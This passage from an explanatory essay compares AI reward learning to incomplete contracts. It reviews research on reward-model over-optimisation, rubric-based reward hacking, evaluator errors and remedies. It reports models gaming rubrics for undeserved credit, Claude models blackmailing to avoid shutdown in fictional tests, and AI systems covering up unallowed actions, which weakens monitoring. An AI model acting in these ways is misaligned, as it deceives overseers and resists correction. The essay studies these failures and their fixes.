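Asking about what the teaching left unsettled wastes less effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on evidence that robots can detect which features of a task are unsettled from patterns in what people have taught them. If the number of broken objects never varied in training, for example, the robot can stay uncertain about that feature and ask people to compare outcomes that differ in it. The method assumes a list of candidate features, such as boxes moved and objects broken. If nobody has put breakages on the list, the robot can't ask about them, just as Filiz-Ozbay's homeowner couldn't ask about a loss she had never considered.

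### Scoring what nobody has judged

In the theorem, the parties report their payoffs after the state has occurred. But most of the judgements used to train a reward model are collected before anyone uses the AI system, so the reward model has to predict what people would say about situations they haven't seen. It is as if the firm had to set the price of an invention based on its opinions of earlier inventions.

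Reward models become less accurate even after modest changes to their inputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar material (guessing would be right half the time). Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Neither change created a new kind of situation. The survey also cites work in which reward models trained on easy tasks helped language models improve at harder ones, so some of what reward models learn carries over.

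Accuracy on a fixed set of examples understates the problem, because a language model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation, in work published in 2023. As training went on, the true quality of the answers rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

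Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in a newer method, in which an AI judge grades each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. They used a cheap judge to train small language models on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on unfamiliar questions, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run, which made it too expensive for training.

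On the medical test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The model was worse after 600 steps than after 240. On the scientific test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge's errors could explain this pattern if they changed as the model changed, though other evidence in the paper also suggests that the model learned shortcuts. A constant bias in the stronger judge could not explain it, because it would only shift the whole curve up or down.

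Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's score on the scientific questions late in training averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak.

### Writing down what a good answer contains

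A rubric requires some of the description that comparisons were meant to avoid, because someone has to say what a good answer contains. A rubric can therefore fail in the same way as a contract that covers only some contingencies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this failure from mistakes by the judge. They trained a language model with either a weak or a strong AI judge, then compared that judge's verdicts with those of three leading models. With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to win credit it didn't deserve. At first, all three leading models rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which it had newly won credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements or was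 just on the right topic.

But a strong judge can't enforce a criterion that nobody wrote into the rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the three leading models compared its answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness.

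The contents of the rubrics suggest why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. A doctor can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead a patient.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights. Their judges were also AI models, which agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but experts might not share their overall preference for the original model. The experiment also used fairly small models. It does show that checking the listed criteria better and improving the list are separate tasks.

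### Judges who can't tell how good the outcome is

Some outcomes are much harder to judge than a broken vase. One example is whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, followed a company's rules during a long exchange with a customer.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic methods of grading agents with human verdicts on 120 episodes. On policy compliance, the methods agreed with people between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, less than the 68.8% that answering "compliant" every time would have achieved. One of the four methods was an AI judge, which mostly erred by passing agents that should have failed. Some of its mistakes may have occurred because 57 of the episodes exceeded its input limit. But the human graders also found policy compliance hard to assess.

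People make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which let errors pass unnoticed. More references in an answer raised their satisfaction even when the answer's credibility was doubtful. A reward model fitted to such judgements will give high scores to long, confident answers with many references, and training will produce more of them.

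These errors differ from the missing value of w2. With more comparisons of the same kind, the designer would estimate the evaluators' preferences more precisely, including their taste for length. To get accurate answers, she has to give the evaluators more time, better tools or a critic that points out mistakes.

### Principles and background knowledge

The box example is deliberately harsh because it gives the robot no prior knowledge of vases. Developers usually build reward models from language models already pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Much of that text implies that people dislike having their belongings broken, so a reward model may give breakages a low score even if no comparison included one. General principles can also help. "Don't damage other people's property" covers vases, lamps and things not yet invented, just as a single sentence can adjust a wage for every possible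 price level.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that text can shape values that examples do not determine. Between pretraining and the usual training on examples of good behaviour, they trained models on documents about a specification, a statement of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical training on examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The equivalent in the box example would be two robots that see the same runs in the same empty room but learn different values of w2 from what they have read. The result is encouraging for a designer who can state good principles, but it also means that the examples alone did not determine the models' values.

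The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Some of these models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by using blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations with users, while the tests required the model to act by itself with software tools. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. One sign of this was that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

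So pretraining had supplied values for the unforeseen situation, but some of them were wrong. When the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose examples of good behaviour for further training, the results were worse than when they used an AI judge with instructions. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations.

They then compared several remedies, using the share of tests in which the model misbehaved.

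| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Almost three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to unforeseen situations. In those conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training carried over to tests in which the model itself had to act. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above, and the resulting model also did better than the others on a broader set of automated tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution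 (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, had a similar effect. In one experiment they lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary training conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

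Training on cases close to the test was less dependable. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model given the broader training. A designer who tested only for blackmail would have thought the training had solved the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues used reasons and principles where Maskin and Tirole used payoffs. They write that nobody can list every situation in which Claude might do harm, and their results suggest that such a list is unnecessary. But they tested a limited number of situations, all of which researchers had thought of, and they say they cannot rule out that Claude would act harmfully in others. They also do not claim that these methods would stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward.

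AI systems can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude-based agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that a remedy can extend to new cases of a familiar problem. They are much weaker evidence about problems nobody has noticed, because public benchmarks already existed for the problems in the study.

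Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarizing experience, without controlled comparisons like those of Kutasov and colleagues, but the summary covers more than one family of tests. The two accounts are compatible, since some training does carry over to unforeseen situations but a developer can't yet count on this without checking. The parties in the theorem are in a much better position because they know the payoffs for certain.

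### Feedback after deployment

If judgements made before deployment don't cover enough cases, the designer can collect more afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that whether she should release the system first and revise its reward later depends on how dangerous the system is in the meantime.

Christiano's experiments in 2017 had already shown that it matters when comparisons are collected during training. The researchers normally kept asking for comparisons between clips as the system's behaviour changed. When they collected them all at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and endlessly hit the ball back and forth. The reward model had learned only part of what makes for good play from the early clips.

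Feedback from deployment has the same advantage, because it concerns situations that actually arise. Once the robot has broken a vase and somebody has complained, the designer's data include a breakage. Such feedback works well for mistakes that are minor, visible and frequent. But the parties in the theorem report after the state has occurred and before they trade, while the complaint comes after the robot has broken the vase.

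The loss depends on how many copies of the system are running. If a vase is worth 500 and one robot breaks one before the designer corrects w2, the loss is 500. If she has released a thousand identical robots and each breaks a vase on the first day, the loss is 500,000. She can reduce this by releasing a few robots first, but they will come across fewer of the rare situations she failed to foresee.

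Judging outcomes also requires someone to notice the damage. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity. If a system successfully hides its mistakes, feedback can make matters worse, because people will approve of outcomes they would otherwise have condemned.

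Asking before acting comes closest to the theorem's timing. The robot has met the vase but hasn't yet touched it, and a person can say what the vase is worth. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfamiliar object is worth 500 and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. Going straight moves 10 boxes but has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −40. Going around is worth 8. If asking takes as long as moving half a box, the expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = 9.3, so the robot should ask.

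An ordinary reward model gives the robot no reason to ask a person. It assigns each outcome a single score, and a robot that treats the score as certain expects to learn nothing from an answer. If w2 is 0, the robot drives into the vase, and if w2 is −50, it goes around every doormat. To know when to ask, it needs an estimate of how uncertain w2 is, and it must recognise that driving on might break something. The person must also be able to foresee what the robot's plan would do, which is easy when the plan involves a vase but hard when it involves a thousand lines of code.
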